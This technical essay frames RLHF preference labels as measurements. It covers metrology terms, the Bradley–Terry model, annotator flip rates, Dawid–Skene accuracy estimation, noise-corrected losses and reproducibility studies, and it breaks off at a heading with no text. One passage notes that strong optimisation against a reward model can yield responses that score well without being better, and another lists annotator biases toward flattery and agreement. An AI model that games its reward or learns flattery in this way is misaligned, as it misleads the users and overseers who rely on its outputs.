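# Human preference labels as measurements: repeatability, calibration and uncertainty budgets

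## Preference labels and the vocabulary of measurement

A preference label records a human annotator's judgement of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Annotators are mostly paid workers, and the responses come from large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Developers collect many of these labels and train their models on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use labels because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or honest answer, but most people can choose between two answers. The model can learn whatever the labels contain, including the annotators' mistakes and habits.

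In metrology, the science of measurement, anyone who reports a measured value must state what quantity was measured and how uncertain the value is. Treating preference labels as measurements means asking for the same information about each label, which usually reaches a training run as a single bit, A or B, without it.

### From a prompt to a trained model

Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, describes how preference labels are collected. A developer typically contracts with a vendor who manages the annotators, and the two agree on instructions, which are often intricate and cover many corner cases and priorities. The annotator sees a pair (one prompt with two responses, usually from the model in training or a closely related one) and marks a preference. Some interfaces ask for a plain choice. Others offer a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B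 much better", or an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow a tie. Anthropic's early work used eight points but reduced the answers to a binary signal before training, so slight and strong preferences for A became the same label. Annotators can also score responses one at a time, say from one to five, and the developer then builds a label by pairing the top-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. How much the interface shapes the answers is still an open question, and Lambert calls its design more an art than a science.

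Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on several models. Models were asked whether they knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replied that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and the user should check a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's reply. The label records that preference but not the reason for it, which could be the correct name, the caution, the fuller sentence, or all of these together. As Lambert points out, a preferred response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

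Developers then fit a reward model, which gives any response to any prompt a numerical score. Liu and colleagues describe the usual construction, in which engineers take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with a unit that outputs one number. This unit takes in the model's internal summary of the prompt and response (a list of 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, a small open model), and training adjusts the weights until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. An optimisation algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation, then adjusts the language model itself to produce higher-scoring responses. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point, because the reward model is an imperfect proxy and strong optimisation can lead to responses that score well without being better. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, omits the separate reward model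 and trains the language model directly on the labels.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting scores to choices takes a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In words: the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference between the two responses' scores. In symbols, with *a* and *b* for the scores of responses A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

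Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference of 1 gives odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, in favour of A. The probability that a label favours A is therefore 0.73, or about 73 labels in every hundred on this pair. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training uses the same formula to find the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. With the scores at 2 and 1, a label for A adds the logarithm of 0.73, which is −0.31, to the total that training maximises. A label for B adds −1.31, lowering the total much more, and moves the two scores closer together.

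Adding ten to both scores leaves every probability unchanged. Pairwise labels therefore identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues stress, and no number of them can show whether a response is good in absolute terms. Unlike a kilogram, whose size doesn't depend on the precision of the scale, the size of a point depends on how inconsistent the choices are. A one-point difference means only that the odds of choosing the higher-scoring response are 2.7 to 1, so if annotators picked A every time, the best-fitting difference would grow without limit.

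### What a measurement needs

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), made up of eight international organisations including ISO and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, maintains two reference works. The first is a vocabulary, known as the VIM, that defines measurement terms. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) also publishes it as the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012). The second is a suite of documents, known as the GUM, that gives rules for evaluating and reporting uncertainty. Its introductory part is the JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023).

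OIML defines measurement as the process of experimentally obtaining one or more values that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity. Measurement requires a description of the quantity that suits the intended use, a procedure, and a calibrated measuring system that follows the procedure. The measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure.

"My weight", for example, is an incomplete description of a measurand because it does not specify whether the person is clothed or has eaten breakfast. A person's mass varies by perhaps a kilogram over a day, and even a very precise scale cannot reduce that spread if the description does not specify the time. OIML calls this component definitional uncertainty and treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand. Only a fuller description, such as "body mass, unclothed, on waking", can reduce it.

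The scale also measures mass indirectly. Its spring shortens under a load, and a measurement model converts the shortening into kilograms. The model has the general form Y = f(X₁, …, X_N), where Y is the measurand and the Xs are the input quantities, here the shortening, the stiffness of the spring and the reading of the empty scale. The result is a measured value and its uncertainty, for instance 69.6 kg with a standard uncertainty of 0.3 kg.

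Some elements of a measurement have counterparts in the annotator's task. The instructions and the interface set out the procedure. The Bradley–Terry formula can serve as the measurement model, since it connects an observed choice to an unobserved difference in scores, but it is an assumption about people, whereas an engineer can test a spring's behaviour on a bench. The measurand, the quantity being measured, is less fully described. Instructions that ask for the "better" response without saying for whom or for what purpose leave definitional uncertainty, which hiring more annotators does not reduce.

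### Error and uncertainty

Error is the measured value minus a reference value. If a scale reads 20.8 kg with a 20.0 kg test weight on it, the error is 0.8 kg. When a person steps on the scale, there is no reference value to subtract, so the error exists but nobody knows its size. One can still state the uncertainty, which *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) describes as how large the error might be. Uncertainty is reported as a standard deviation (a standard uncertainty) or as an interval.

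JCGM describes uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after measuring, whereas the VIM formally defines it as a number characterising the spread of values attributed to the measurand. Metrologists have not settled which should be the definition. According to the minutes in JCGM's *Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology 28th Meeting* (2026), about 450 people gave an opinion on adopting the "doubt" wording at a webinar in July 2025. Two-thirds were in favour, but half also wanted more justification before deciding. The VIM working group kept the old definition in its draft.

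Error has a random part and a systematic part. Random error varies unpredictably between repeated measurements. Someone who steps on and off the scale five times may see 70.2, 70.6, 70.4, 70.3 and 70.5 kg. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably. If the empty scale shows 0.8 kg, all five readings are 0.8 kg too high, and so is their average of 70.4 kg. Taking more readings would not reduce this error. OIML reserves the word "bias" for an estimate of the systematic error, but most writers also use it for the error itself.

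An annotator who judges the same pair of responses twice and chooses differently, for no reason she can identify, shows what looks like random error. An annotator who favours longer responses regardless of content shows bias, and if her colleagues share that bias, their majority vote will too. Lambert lists several such tendencies: favouring verbosity, favouring particular formatting, giving too much weight to how a response begins, and favouring answers that flatter or agree with the user. But calling any of these a bias assumes a reference for what the label should record. Preferring long answers is an error only if length is not part of that reference.

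### Repeatability and reproducibility

How closely repeated measurements agree depends on what stays the same between them, so metrologists name the conditions. Repeatability is agreement between measurements made over a short time with the same procedure, operator, measuring system, operating conditions and place. The five weighings above are a repeatability test. Reproducibility is agreement when the place, operator and measuring system all change, as when a friend across town weighs the same person on a different scale. OIML places intermediate precision between the two, for measurements made at one place over an extended period during which operators or calibrations may change.

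For preference labels, repeatability is how closely labels agree when the same annotator judges the same pair again under the same instructions and on the same interface. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the annotator, instructions, interface, vendor or date changes. These terms fit annotators less well than they fit scales. An annotator who remembers her earlier choice may simply repeat it, which makes her look more repeatable than she is. She is also both the operator and the instrument, which are separate in a weighing. If two scales disagree about a person's weight, at least one is wrong, but if two annotators disagree about a pair, one may have misread it or each may have correctly reported her own preference.

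Good repeatability is also no evidence of a correct reading. The scale with the 0.8 kg offset could repeat itself to the gram.

### Type A and Type B evaluation

The GUM allows two ways to evaluate a standard uncertainty. Type A evaluation applies statistics to repeated observations. The five weighings have a mean of 70.4 kg. Their standard deviation, using the formula in Piano, is the square root of the summed squared deviations over n − 1, or 0.16 kg. Dividing this by the square root of five gives the standard uncertainty of the mean, 0.07 kg.

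Type B evaluation uses any other knowledge: a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification, published values, what is known about drift, or limits from experience. A display that moves in steps of 0.1 kg can be off by up to 0.05 kg in either direction because of rounding. If every error in that range is equally likely, the standard deviation is 0.05 divided by the square root of three, about 0.03 kg. The same calculation converts a manufacturer's guarantee of plus or minus 0.5 kg to a standard deviation of 0.29 kg, four times the figure from the repeated weighings. The main source of uncertainty therefore doesn't show up in the scatter of the five readings.

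Type A and Type B refer to the kind of evidence behind an uncertainty estimate. They do not correspond to random error and bias, because either kind of evidence can inform an estimate of either error. Both types of estimate are expressed as standard deviations, so they can be combined.

If seven of ten labels on a pair favour A, coding A as 1 and B as 0 gives a mean of 0.70, a standard deviation of 0.48 and a standard uncertainty of the mean of 0.15. This is a Type A evaluation, and what it measures depends on who gave the labels. Ten labels from one annotator reflect her consistency, while ten labels from ten annotators mix individual consistency with differences between annotators. If the pair has only one label, n − 1 is zero and the standard deviation is undefined, so any uncertainty estimate has to come from statistics on other pairs or from Type B knowledge.

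Type B knowledge about labels might be an earlier project's estimate of how often annotators reverse their choices on similar material, or a test in which 54 per cent of annotators (an illustrative figure) chose the left of two identical responses. It is easy to leave out because nothing in the dataset points to it. JCGM warns against omitting any source of uncertainty that contributes meaningfully, and says that evaluating uncertainty is neither a routine task nor a purely mathematical one.

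### Two meanings of calibration

In metrology, calibration has two steps. The first is to measure reference objects of known value and uncertainty and establish how the instrument's readings relate to those values. The second is to use that relation to convert later readings into results. For example, if test weights of 20, 40 and 60 kg read 20.8, 40.8 and 60.8 kg on a bathroom scale, the scale has a constant offset. The owner subtracts 0.8 kg from later readings, so a reading of 70.4 kg becomes 69.6 kg. The correction is uncertain because the values of the test weights are, and that uncertainty remains in the result.

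The test weights in turn need calibrating against better ones, and so on up to a national standard and the definition of the kilogram. A result has metrological traceability if an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations links it to a reference. Uncertainty grows with each link away from the reference. OIML notes that even a complete chain does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose or that nobody has made a mistake.

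Annotators have no reference standard for helpfulness to be calibrated against. A developer can mix in pairs with agreed answers and count how often annotators match them. This resembles the first step of calibration, but the agreed answers usually come from other people's judgement and would need an uncertainty of their own. Data vendors use "calibration" even more loosely. Lambert describes contracts of about six weeks whose opening weeks are for "further calibration", by which he means narrowing the goals and methods until the data look right. OIML would call that adjustment, which it expressly distinguishes from calibration.

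Machine-learning researchers use "calibration" in another sense. A model has good probability calibration when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among all the pairs where a reward model gives the first response a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, annotators should choose it about 73 per cent of the time. This compares the model with the labels themselves, so if annotators favour longer answers out of habit, a reward model that predicts the habit exactly has perfect probability calibration and reproduces the full bias. Metrological calibration would need a reference outside the labels, and such references are scarce.

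### What is the measurand?

A preference label can count as a measurement because the annotator is ordering two things. OIML accepts ordinal quantities, which one can rank but not add or subtract. Its examples include a patient's own rating of abdominal pain from zero to five, so the quantity can be a feeling. A strict metrologist could object that "A" or "B" looks like a nominal property, which has no magnitude and which OIML excludes from measurement, as with a country code or the colour of a paint sample, but the label records an order as well as a name. JCGM also takes a broad view and lets the measured property belong to a virtual object or an event.

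The objection may matter less in future. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went out to a vote in April, keeps ordinal quantities within measurement. It also adds a chapter on the "examination" of nominal properties, with its own entries for uncertainty, calibration and traceability. Most measurement concepts would therefore still apply whether a label is treated as an ordinal quantity or a nominal property, though some would have different names. JCGM's working group on uncertainty has also begun to look at AI classification, after a workshop in November 2025.

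The Bradley–Terry model requires more than an ordering. In the VIM, differences between ordinal quantities have no physical meaning, but the model estimates a difference in reward, which training then increases. Going from "A over B" to "A is ahead by one point" assumes that a stable score underlies the choices.

Liu and colleagues give the standard account of that score, in which every response to every prompt has an unobserved reward that measures its quality, and labels are noisy evidence of that reward. The measurand can also be defined in other ways, which changes what counts as an error. Suppose an annotator had instead preferred "Jacob Zuma" as the answer to the South African question because it was short. If the measurand is factual accuracy, her label is an error, because Zuma left office in 2018. If it is what she would rather read, the label may be correct. If it is the share of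 all users who would prefer the short reply, her label is one draw from a population, and it makes little sense to call a single draw right or wrong. She may also have had no preference until she was asked for one, in which case there was no existing quantity for the label to measure.

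## Labels as noisy readings of one shared reward

Most reward models rest on the standard assumption that labels are noisy evidence of an underlying reward. Every annotator's label on a pair is then a draw from the same preference probability, apart from an occasional slip. Disagreement is mostly random error, which developers can deal with by collecting more labels or modelling the noise. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes this idealised annotator as the backbone of mainstream reward models, an assumption developers often make without realising it.

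Collecting more labels for a pair reduces the uncertainty at a known rate. Suppose a developer picks m annotators at random to label one pair, and each label favours response A with probability p. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the standard proof that the observed share of labels for A is an unbiased estimate of p, with variance p(1 − p)/m. At p = 0.7, the standard uncertainty of that share falls from 0.46 with one label to 0.05 with a hundred.

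Most developers spread their labelling budget over many pairs, often with one label each, instead of buying a hundred labels for one pair. The averaging then happens in training. Because the same weights score every response, random errors on different pairs push the weights in different directions and tend to cancel. Anthropic's early assistant project relied heavily on this. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did not filter annotators by the quality of their labels. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. Reward-model accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels. The largest reward model also agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, although it had learned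 from those annotators. Cancelling errors would produce this result, but the comparison used only about 320 pairs, too few for a slight difference to be strong evidence.

OpenAI's summarisation project supports the same conclusion. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried leaving out labels that annotators were less sure of, and also annotators who agreed less with the researchers. Neither helped the reward model. The low-confidence labels improved it less than the others did, but it still did better with them than without them.

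### What a flip does to a score

Let p be the probability that an annotator means to choose A, and let e be the flip rate, the probability that the recorded label is the opposite of the one she meant. A recorded label favours A in two cases. Either she meant A and the label is right, which has probability (1 − e)p, or she meant B and the label flipped, which has probability e(1 − p). Together:

P(label favours A) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

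If an error-free label would favour A with probability p = 0.9, and each label is flipped with probability e = 0.2, then the expected share of labels favouring A is (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.74. The true score difference, in log-odds, is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, but the difference estimated from the labels is ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, less than half as large.

Flips don't change which response leads as long as the flip rate e is below 0.5. They multiply the preference probability's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2e, which here reduces it from 0.40 to 0.24. On this pair, a developer therefore needs about six times as many labels to be as sure which response leads as without flips.

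Collecting more labels doesn't recover the missing part of the difference, though. Even a million labels would only give a more precise estimate of the recorded share, 0.74. Random errors in individual labels bias the score, and a developer who wants the true difference has to correct for that bias.

Larger differences also shrink proportionally more. At e = 0.2, a true difference of 0.20 falls to 0.12, which keeps 60 per cent of it, while a true difference of 4.60 falls to 1.35, which keeps less than 30 per cent. No fitted difference on a single pair can exceed 1.39, because the recorded share can't exceed 0.8. If flip rates vary between pairs, the fitted differences can be in the wrong order. A technical pair with p = 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.3 gives a recorded share of 0.66, while a pair that is easier to read, with p = 0.75 and a flip rate of 0.1, gives 0.70. Both shares favour the right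 response, but the reward model would fit a larger difference to the second pair even though the first pair's true difference is larger.

This is why a Bradley–Terry score is in units of annotator noise. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that makes the dependence explicit, with a reliability parameter β for the annotator:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(a − b))

(In this formula e is the base of natural logarithms, not the flip rate.) The labels determine only the product β(a − b). Rewards four points apart with β = 0.5 produce the same labels as rewards one point apart with β = 2. The standard model sets β to 1 for every annotator, so its scores depend on the annotators' consistency as well as the rewards, much as a signal-to-noise ratio depends on the noise as well as the signal. A two-point lead in one dataset is comparable to a two-point lead in another only if the annotators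 were equally consistent.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats the same parameter, β, as an inverse temperature, where 1 is the idealised annotator and 0 is one who answers at random. A low β shrinks every reward difference by the same factor, so mistakes concentrate on close pairs, whereas random flips affect easy and hard pairs alike. Uniform shrinkage is fairly harmless in training because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point, and developers tune that penalty anyway.

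### Agreement rates from 2020 to 2022

The early RLHF papers reported how often two people chose the same response, but didn't estimate the flip rate e. One can convert an agreement rate into e by assuming that every pair has a definite better response (p = 1) and that both judges flip independently at the same rate. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is (1 − e)² + e². The last column below gives the resulting value of e.

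Two of the rates come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT.

| Study | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Flip rate under these assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with researchers | 77 ± 2% | 13% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73 ± 4% | 16% |
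| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with each other, training data | 72% | 17% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who supplied the training labels | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 16% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who supplied none | 77.3 ± 1.3% | 13% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with annotators | about 63% | 25% |

Choosing at random would give 50 per cent agreement, so these rates are less impressive than they look. Agreement also varies widely. In the summarisation project, agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65 per cent for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85 per cent for the most proficient on the easiest. Later work reports similar rates. *HREF* (2024), which tests how well models follow instructions, used four annotators per pair, all of whom had passed a qualification test. It reported 67 per cent agreement overall,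 with a range of 59.5 to 74.3 per cent across eleven kinds of task.

A result from Stiennon and colleagues allows a rough check on the shared-reward account. On pairs with several labels, taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. If everyone independently flips 17 per cent of their labels, a majority of three is right about 92 per cent of the time and should agree with a researcher about 78 per cent of the time, close to the observed 77 per cent. If the disagreement came entirely from pairs that everyone labelled at random, the majority vote would not have raised agreement.

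Reward models predict the labels of new annotators almost as well as those of the annotators they were trained on. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4 per cent on annotators whose labels the model had seen and 69.6 per cent on the rest. Annotators agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, but this isn't necessarily the ceiling for a reward model. A model that always picked the more popular response would match 73 per cent of labels if the disagreement were concentrated in pairs where annotators were equally likely to choose either response, and 84 per cent if it were spread evenly across all pairs.

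### Estimating annotator accuracy without an answer key

An overall flip rate treats all annotators alike. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each annotator's accuracy without knowing the right answers, and it remains the usual starting point. It requires several annotators to judge the same items, and it estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, a table showing how often they give each answer for each possible true answer.

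Annotators' accuracies can be estimated from how often they agree with each other. Suppose there are two equally common answers and three annotators who are right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the first agrees with each of the others on 58 per cent of items, while the other two agree with each other on 52 per cent. Those three agreement rates are enough to solve for the three accuracies without any known correct answers, provided the annotators are on the whole better than chance. With two annotators there is only one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies, so more information is needed. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two AI classifiers and started it from 400 human annotations.

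In practice the method alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out in full:

1. Given the current accuracies, compute the probability of each true answer for each item. If the 90 per cent annotator chose A and both 60 per cent annotators chose B, the odds for A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, a probability of 0.8. The majority vote would have gone to B.
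2. Given those probabilities, recompute each annotator's accuracy. This item counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for the first annotator and 0.2 for each of the others.

The steps repeat until the numbers settle. A first guess usually comes from majority votes.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid–Skene with majority voting in a simulation of 1,500 items and twelve annotators, of whom five were good, five were mediocre and two were mostly wrong. With three to seven votes per item, Dawid–Skene recovered the true answer six to seven percentage points more often. Its advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points without the two bad annotators. Since the simulation generated independent errors around a known truth, these results show how much Dawid–Skene gains when its assumptions hold.

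*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to preference labels. It averages the diagonal of each annotator's confusion matrix into a reliability score, trains on the most probable preference for each pair, and drops pairs where the most probable answer is a tie. The paper's argument that the score doesn't penalise annotators who drew the ambiguous pairs seems only partly right. On a pair that stays at 50–50, every annotator gets credit for half a correct answer, which lowers a good annotator's score. An extension called GLAD addresses this by giving each item its own difficulty.

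Most preference datasets have too little overlap for any of this, because the typical pair has one label. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, avoid the problem when the aim is to rank a fixed set of AI models that recur in many comparisons. They assume that each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin. This is the flip formula again, with e = (1 − q)/2, so a flip rate of 0.2 describes someone who pays attention 60 per cent of the time. If one response has a 90 per cent chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model, such an annotator's label gets a weight of 0.73 if she picks that response and 0.23 if she picks the other.

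They tested the method on a ranking of 28 image-compression models, resampling the annotators 10,000 times. With unscreened annotators it found the reference winner in 61 per cent of resamples, against 24 per cent for a Bradley–Terry model that trusts everyone equally. With screened annotators both were right about 99 per cent of the time or more, and the full rankings were hardly better in either case. Careful recruitment did more than the statistics. (Two of the authors worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells such evaluations and paid for the data.)

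### Correcting the loss

A developer can also leave the labels alone and change the training objective. The older way to do this is label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the chosen response to, say, 0.8 instead of 1. This stops the model from becoming extremely confident about a single label, but it does not undo the shrinkage in score differences. It has the same arithmetic effect as a second round of random label flips, so it shrinks the differences further. On the worked pair, where 74 per cent of labels favour A, smoothing by 0.2 moves the target to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.64 and the score difference from 1.05 to 0.59.

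A noise-corrected loss applies the flip formula to the model's own prediction before comparing it with the label. The current form comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. With d for the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and a = e/(1 − e), their loss is

loss = −log [(exp(d) + a) / (exp(d) + 1)]

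Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of e + (1 − 2e) times the model's probability for the chosen response. On the worked pair, training settles where 0.2 + 0.6 × probability = 0.74, so the probability is 0.9 and the difference is 2.20 again. Under the ordinary loss, the labels that contradict the model most strongly have the most influence on training, and those are often the flipped ones. The corrected loss reduces their influence toward zero as the contradiction grows.

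Wang and colleagues tested it on reward models by having a language model write 20 responses to each prompt, letting the reward model choose one, and asking GPT-5 whether the choice beat the language model's default answer. These are the win rates, in per cent, on the original labels:

| Language model and dataset | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Anthropic dialogues | 80.0 | 80.7 | 81.4 |
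| Llama-3.2-3B, Reddit summaries | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.8 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, Anthropic dialogues | 63.4 | 64.2 | 67.6 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, Reddit summaries | 81.3 | 80.4 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 68.9 | 66.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 54.3 | 52.9 | 64.6 |

The corrected loss performs best in every row, sometimes narrowly, and its lead over the ordinary loss on the dialogues and summaries grew when the researchers deliberately flipped 40 per cent of the labels. With direct preference optimisation, the gains on the original labels ranged from about 4 to 14 points. These results are good evidence for the loss but weaker evidence about the labels, because the researchers did not know the flip rate and tuned the parameter a like any other training setting. A loss that ignores strongly contradictory labels could help for reasons other than undoing flips.

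The main difficulty is that the flip rate is unknown. Wang and colleagues, who put typical noise at 20 to 40 per cent, prove that a developer can safely overestimate it if the true preference on every pair is certain. The guarantee fails when preferences are graded. On the worked pair, assuming a flip rate of 0.25 instead of 0.20 raises the fitted difference from 2.20 to 3.89, and assuming 0.30 makes it infinite. A developer cannot detect the mistake from the labels on that pair, because a recorded share of 0.74 fits p = 0.9 with 20 per cent flips, p = 0.98 with 25 per cent, or p = 0.74 with none.

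### Reducing noise at the source

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, prefer to prevent labeling errors. They define noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, and trace it to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and plain mistakes. Drawing on the social sciences, they recommend running a small pilot and checking whether the task or the instructions caused each disagreement. They also recommend training annotators with practice rounds, keeping sessions short because tired people make more errors, and writing instructions that are clear but not exhaustive.

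The early projects offer some evidence that the design of the labelling process affects agreement. The summarisation team gave annotators paid training, detailed instructions, a chat room and regular feedback, and the InstructGPT team did much the same. Anthropic mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and reported the lowest agreement of the three. The tasks and annotators also differed, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to design. And in the InstructGPT project, annotators who had skipped the screening test agreed with each other more than those who had taken it.

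High agreement can also be the wrong goal. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose detailed coding rules produced consistent labels but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. They think a single true label exists only for tasks like counting the words in a document. In their own survey, they trained participants to judge whether questions called for a subjective answer and removed the six who failed an attention check. The remaining 80 still agreed only slightly more than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

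### Independent errors and one target

Averaging, Dawid–Skene and the corrected losses all need errors to be independent, or nearly so, but one annotator's errors often aren't. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. If the annotator misread the prompt, the mistake can affect all 36. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfit in a single pass when they shuffled such pairs as if they were separate data, so they kept each prompt's pairs together. Errors that many annotators share are worse, because Dawid–Skene would count the agreement as accuracy.

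The account also requires all annotators to be reading the same quantity. *Judging with Confidence* defines the preference probability as an average of annotators' individual probabilities, and notes that these may all be 0 or 1. Suppose 74 per cent of annotators firmly prefer A, 26 per cent firmly prefer B, and nobody mislabels. The labels look the same as those of the worked pair, but the flip rate is zero and 1.05 is the correct score difference for that population. A loss that assumes 20 per cent flips would give 2.20, because it treats most of the people who prefer B as mistaken about their own preference.

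## Repeatability and reproducibility studies of annotators

A 74 to 26 split in the labels on a pair could come from annotators' mistakes or from real disagreement between them. Asking the same people again helps distinguish the two, because someone with a firm preference should choose the same response twice and someone who is guessing often won't. Metrologists run this kind of test before they rely on an instrument. They take repeated readings of the same objects to find out how much the readings scatter, what the scatter depends on, and therefore which differences the instrument can detect.

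### What a crowdsourced dataset can resolve

AI researchers often compare two systems on a dataset of human judgements and report the higher score as an improvement. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) asked whether such a dataset can detect small differences between systems. Their example was WS353, a list of 353 word pairs that annotators had rated for similarity from 0 to 10, with at least 13 ratings per pair. To test a system that predicts word similarity, researchers compared its ranking of the pairs with the ranking by average human rating. The method also applies to preference labels, though the numbers don't, because rating word similarity is a different task from choosing between responses.

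The ratings of a typical word pair had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Welty and colleagues then collected the whole dataset again from 50 online workers under the original guidelines. The new averages had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the old ones, but some changed greatly. The average for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19. Many of the largest changes involved names, and time had passed since the first collection.

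To find the resolution, the smallest difference the dataset can detect, they showed new annotators two word pairs at once and asked which pair was more alike, or whether both were equally alike. These direct comparisons matched the original averages 95 per cent of the time only when the averages were at least 1.8 points apart. About 46 per cent of the differences in the dataset are smaller than that.

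Welty and colleagues also scored four published systems against each annotator separately. The mean correlations ran from 0.50 to 0.56, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13 across annotators, and t-tests showed no significant difference between any two systems. They concluded that the dataset can't be used to distinguish the four. That goes a little too far, because their tests treated the annotators behind each system's scores as different people. They were the same people, so a paired test would have been more sensitive. The systems also ranked in the same order on the original ratings and on two re-runs. Their scores shifted so much, however, that the worst system on the original data (0.739) scored higher than the best system on the second re-run (0.670). Comparing scores across versions of the dataset would therefore be badly misleading, though comparing systems on one version might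 not be.

Welty and colleagues call the agreement between different annotators repeatability. In the VIM's terms, a new annotator is a new operator, so their figure is closer to reproducibility. The original list repeated one word pair as a check, but a single repeat is not enough to estimate each annotator's consistency.

### A coefficient of variation for human evaluation

Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, applies the VIM definitions without changing them. Her first example is a 2,000-year-old neck ring in the British Museum, which staff weighed seven times over thirty years, with readings from 87.2 to 92 grams. She summarises the spread with a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, corrected for small samples:

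CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × 100 × s / mean

Here n is the number of measurements and s is their standard deviation. All seven weighings give 2.61 per cent. The four from 2021, made on two scales, give 0.52 per cent, and repeat weighings on the same scales give 0.11 per cent for one set and zero for the other. The scales therefore account for little of the spread. Most of it probably comes from a conservation treatment in 1991, when the museum removed dirt with a scalpel and put the ring in acid.

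Belz recommends the same order for AI evaluations. Researchers first repeat a measurement with everything held constant to get a baseline, then change chosen conditions and see how much the spread grows. Even software needs the baseline. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) collected 513 scores that researchers had tried to reproduce under the same conditions, and only 77 matched the original exactly. Belz takes the difference between the two coefficients as the effect of the changed condition, but independent sources of variation add as variances, so subtracting the squares is more accurate. With 0.11 as the baseline for the neck ring, the effect of changing scales is √(0.52² − 0.11²), about 0.51 per cent, instead of 0.41.

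In Belz's example of a human evaluation, annotators rated Dutch football reports written by a program. A second team repeated the study with new annotators and a new interface, and CV* came to 13.2 per cent for clarity and 16.4 per cent for fluency. Each figure is based on only two scores, so it describes these two studies but is of little use for predicting future ones. The figures also depend on where the rating scale starts. Belz calculated them after shifting the scale from 1–7 to 0–6. On the original scale, the same scores gave 11.0 and 13.5 per cent.

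The coefficient of variation is awkward for preference labels because it depends on the mean. If the share of labels for A averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the coefficient is about 7 per cent, but if the same labels are counted as a share for B, the average is 0.3 and the coefficient is about 17 per cent. The problem is worse for reward scores, because adding ten to all of them changes the coefficient without changing the differences between them. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), which repeated a human evaluation of a translation-error detector, used CV* only for the numerical results and an agreement coefficient for the labels. For a study of individual labels, it is better to use variances directly, as factories do.

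### The factory gauge study

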